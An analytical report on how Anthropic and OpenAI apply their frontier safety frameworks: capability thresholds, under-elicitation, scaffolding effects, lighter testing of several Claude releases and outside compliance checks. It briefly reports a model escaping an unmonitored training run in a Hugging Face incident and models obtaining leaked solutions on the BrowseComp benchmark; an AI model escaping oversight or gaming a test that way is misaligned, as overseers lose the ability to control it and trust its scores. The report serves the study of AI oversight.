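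OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at its High level, and also during development if the model is at its Critical level. A dispute over the High level shows how scaffolding can affect which safeguards apply. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts had accused OpenAI of omitting required protections against misalignment from GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this.

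A scaffold with lasting memory is one of the things most likely to give a model that autonomy. On OpenAI's interpretation, a new scaffold could therefore require additional safeguards without changing the model's cybersecurity rating, and a developer that looked only at the rating would not notice.

Monitoring can help contain a model whose abilities its developer has underestimated, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computation.

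## How the triggers have been applied

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it published a short review of how well it had followed that version. The company listed four ways it had fallen short during the first year and judged that each had posed minimal risk.

### Anthropic's first-year review

In the least serious case, Anthropic finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and said its teams had used the extra time to improve elicitation. It did not name the models it tested, so it is unclear whether the round covered a model already on sale.

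Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it thought better measured work that takes an expert two to eight hours, but it had not updated the policy. Stein-Perlman, who had criticized the "routinely" wording, at first accused the company of treating a threshold in its policy as a mere warning line. Another participant in the discussion concluded from the text that the 50% pass mark applied to any tasks of the right kind and difficulty, because Anthropic had presented the original five as examples. Stein-Perlman then withdrew the accusation.

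The third shortfall, which matters more for scaffolding, was that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Both techniques were easy to use and well known by 2024. Anthropic nevertheless believed the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low.

The employee on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team put it differently in the forum discussion. The employee wrote that the models had been significantly under-elicited, but were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. Stein-Perlman did not believe Anthropic's original statement, but agreed that the models would probably have stayed below the thresholds.

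This defence depends on knowing how far the models were from the threshold. The fourth shortfall concerned that distance, because Anthropic had not designed the tests in one domain around the sixfold buffer. The employee may well have been right about the 2024 models, but the conclusion rested on staff's judgement of how far away the thresholds were.

Anthropic responded with one change to the trigger, a longer interval between tests. It also began to track gaps in elicitation systematically.

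### Releases below the bar for a full assessment

Under its rules from October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic had to do a comprehensive assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. Its system cards show how it handled four releases that it considered too small or too similar to earlier models to need its most demanding tests.

| Model | Anthropic's reason for lighter testing | What it ran | What it left out |
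|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | met neither condition relative to Opus 4 | automated tests | trials with people, expert red-teaming, new government tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | below the "notably more capable" standard | automated tests for levels 3 and 4 | trials with people and outside expert red-teaming on weapons |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | a smaller class of model, not at the frontier | automated tests, mainly for level 3 | trials with people, expert red-teaming, government tests before release |
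| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | not notably more capable than Opus 4.6 | automated tests for levels 3 and 4 | trials with people, expert red-teaming, a full sabotage risk report |

Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task when a model helps them. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. Both methods are slow and expensive, but they can reveal problems that automated tests miss.

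**Claude Opus 4.1.** Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the model with Claude Opus 4, which the company had assessed in May. Only about three months had passed, so the six-month condition did not apply. The other condition was a fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic described the improvements as incremental but gave no figure, so an outsider cannot tell whether the rise was 1.2x or 3.8x. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion made the testing, and the whole system card, optional.

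The voluntary tests mostly supported the decision. On 35 hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each, Opus 4.1 solved 18 and Opus 4 solved 16. On several AI research tasks, Opus 4.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 4. On 42 hard software problems, it solved an average of 18.4, up from 16.6. The pass mark was half, or 21, so Opus 4.1 fell 2.6 problems short, compared with 4.4 for Opus 4. If a scaffold had helped Opus 4.1 solve three more, it would have passed, and Anthropic could not have used one of its simpler arguments that the model had not reached the thresholds for automated AI research.

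One of these tests turned out to understate what the model could do. On the second of two long virology tasks, Opus 4.1 scored 0.67 and Opus 4 scored 0.72, which Anthropic described at the time as slightly poorer performance. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained that Opus 4.1 had scored lower because testers had used a version with safety training. The mistake probably did little harm, since Opus 4.1 already had level 3 safeguards. But the policy's elicitation rules for a comprehensive assessment called for testers to minimise refusals, and the version they used might refuse the task.

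The decision on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to check. Anthropic reported that the model beat Opus 4.1 on many tests and had made substantial gains in reasoning and mathematics, yet fell below the standard for a comprehensive assessment. Both can be true, because a model can score better on many tests without a fourfold rise in effective compute. But in explaining the decision, Anthropic again gave no multiple and did not specify which earlier model was the baseline.

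Anthropic did much of the elicitation that a comprehensive assessment would have required, even though the trigger had not been met. It tested several versions of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and used the highest score from any of them. For the weapons tests, it provided tools and agentic harnesses, studied the model's failures and rewrote the prompts to address them.

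Anthropic did not equip the model equally well for every test. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology, the model had no search or bioinformatics tools, yet it matched or beat the human baseline on three of the four parts. With tools, it might have done so on the fourth as well. That would not have changed the safeguards, because Anthropic could not clearly rule out the level 3 risks and applied level 3 safeguards as a precaution.

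Anthropic released **Claude Haiku 4.5** with the weaker level 2 safeguards, so a missed capability would have mattered more than in the other three cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) compares the model with Claude Sonnet 4, which also had level 2 safeguards. Haiku scored clearly lower on three of five biology tests and about the same on a set of hard software problems.

The two long virology tasks gave conflicting results. As a guide, Anthropic treated scores below 0.5 as reassuring, scores above 0.8 as a sign that a model might need level 3 safeguards, and scores in between as a reason for further evaluation. Haiku scored 0.76 on the first task, above Sonnet 4's 0.60, but only 0.17 on the second, where Sonnet 4 scored 0.58. Anthropic reasoned that the second result showed Haiku was not reliably good at designing genetic sequences, and considered the results together sufficient to rule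 out level 3.

That reading of the scores is reasonable, but it relies heavily on one failure. If Haiku had trouble using the tools but didn't lack the knowledge, a better scaffold might have raised the second score. Trials with people or expert red-teaming might have helped settle the question, but Anthropic did neither.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026, a week before it abandoned the "notably more capable" rule. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it scored the same as or lower than Opus 4.6 on most of the automated tests. Anthropic gave the two models the same level of safeguards.

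Sonnet 4.6 exceeded most of the scores that Anthropic used as early warnings for automated AI research. The company did not believe that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, but thought it "plausible that models equipped with highly effective scaffolding may be close" to that threshold. This is an unusually direct acknowledgement that a scaffold could change an assessment's outcome.

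Anthropic dealt with the possibility by applying the safeguards for the higher threshold in advance. It kept the model's weights under level 3 security and relied largely on the sabotage risk report it had already published for Opus 4.6, adding a short analysis of how the arguments applied to Sonnet. This protects people even if nobody can measure the effect of a future scaffold, but without that measurement a developer can't use the approach to decide when the next level of safeguards will be necessary.

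All four decisions were Anthropic's, so they do not show how often OpenAI or Google has made a similar choice. OpenAI's decisions about GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, described earlier, concerned what level a new model had reached and which safeguards it needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI promised in its 2025 framework to publish results for "major deployments", so a decision that an update is too small to test could easily stay private.

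### Comparisons with the most capable model

Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has continued to justify releases by comparing them with stronger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, states that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, because Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models were more capable. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. Anthropic tested both new models before release.

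Both upgrades had better agentic performance than their predecessors. Anthropic also rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Comparing it with the previous Sonnet would therefore have shown an increase in risk, but Anthropic compared it with the frontier, which gave the company a reason not to treat the model as a new extreme.

Comparing a release with the strongest model makes sense if the stronger model has been thoroughly assessed and the weaker one gets the same safeguards. But a model that is weaker "overall" could still gain more from a new scaffold than the stronger one does. The EU Code's exemption for similarly safe models has the same problem.

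### Tests of models already in use

None of these decisions involved formally reassessing an older model because scaffolds had improved or six months had passed. Anthropic's public log of policy updates, which runs from October 2024 to May 2026, lists no such reassessment either. The late round of tests in 2024 comes closest, since its deadline was based on the calendar, but Anthropic did not disclose which models were tested.

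Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so six months of better elicitation had accumulated by November. The log contains no record of a new assessment of Opus 4, although Anthropic could have done one without listing it there. Anthropic may not have been required to do one if a full assessment of a newer model restarted the six-month period.

Anthropic does, however, retest older models for comparison with new ones. For the release of Opus 4.1, it used an improved version of its automated auditor, an AI agent that puts other models into difficult simulated situations. The auditor ran 1,160 conversations with each of three models, two of which, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, were already on sale. These runs measured behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse, so they were not a new assessment of dangerous capabilities, but they show that running an old model through a new testing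 tool is practical.

Scores for older models have also changed slightly from one card to the next. On a set of questions about engineering harmless biological systems, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.48 in its own card and 0.506 in the card for Sonnet 4.6 five months later. Anthropic may have repeated the test, changed the questions or marked the answers differently. The difference is well within the 0.08 margin of error Anthropic gave for the first score.

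Anthropic has documented one partial retest in more detail, though on a general benchmark. In March 2026 it improved its method for detecting cheating on BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure information online, then rechecked Sonnet 4.6's results from the previous month. In runs where several copies of the model worked together, the new method flagged 11 more suspicious answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and reran those problems. The model still solved five, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 still solved 8 of 11 problems after a similar check.

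For the best single-agent result, Anthropic marked nine answers wrong without rerunning the problems, which lowered the score to 74.01%. The multi-agent arrangement therefore scored about eight points higher with the same model, though it may have used more computation. Anthropic revisited the results because it had found a fault that made them too high. A developer checking for scaffolding gains would instead need to look for reasons why an old score had become too low.

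Incidents can also prompt a review. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning and tightened its monitoring in response to what a model had done. Those steps alone did not show how much a newer scaffold would add to the capabilities of a model already in use.

### Outside checks on compliance

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, and outsiders knew about the three-day delay and the weak elicitation because the company chose to disclose them. Critics in the forum discussion wanted independent auditors. One Anthropic employee replied that no outside organisation could do this yet, and that the company had promised to seek expert feedback and fund new evaluators.

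Someone from METR disagreed with part of this. They said METR had limited staff and could not promise thorough tests at short notice, but the companies' reluctance to share information and access was a bigger obstacle. METR could also do less demanding work, such as checking a company's evaluations against a list of good practices or placing an employee inside the company to observe. Such an observer might notice that testers were using last year's scaffold, even if METR had no time to repeat the tests.

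Anthropic has since created more formal checks. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. In March 2026, it published a revised policy under which employees can ask informally whether something might be a violation. The log, which ends in May 2026, contains no findings from an outside compliance review, although Anthropic's policy has called for one about once a year since October 2024.

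OpenAI's record on audits is weaker, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In its first framework, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluation results. The reviewer concluded that the company ignored both this promise and its commitment to test versions of a model fine-tuned for misuse, but offered little detailed evidence for either charge. If OpenAI did skip the fine-tuned versions, its tests may have understated what an attacker could do. Under the 2025 framework, outside evaluation happens only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it.

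Some commentators compare system cards with the policies. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi found that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help people who wanted to make such weapons, but under the new wording it must be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. thezvi considered it a weakening because fewer models would meet the new threshold.

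Anthropic said it changed the threshold because the new one better tracked the danger it was concerned about. Either way, a model that stays below the threshold in a later test may do so because the threshold moved, and readers would notice this only if they compared both versions of the policy.

The evidence that would settle most of these questions is private, which limits what careful reading can establish. One commentator who broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Opus 4.5 said that the system card alone would have left them much less certain. They had also relied on other evidence, including METR's measurements, and on the assumption that the model was not a big jump from earlier ones. That assumption is in doubt when an older model is run in a new scaffold, and outsiders can't check it unless the developer has run the test and published the result.
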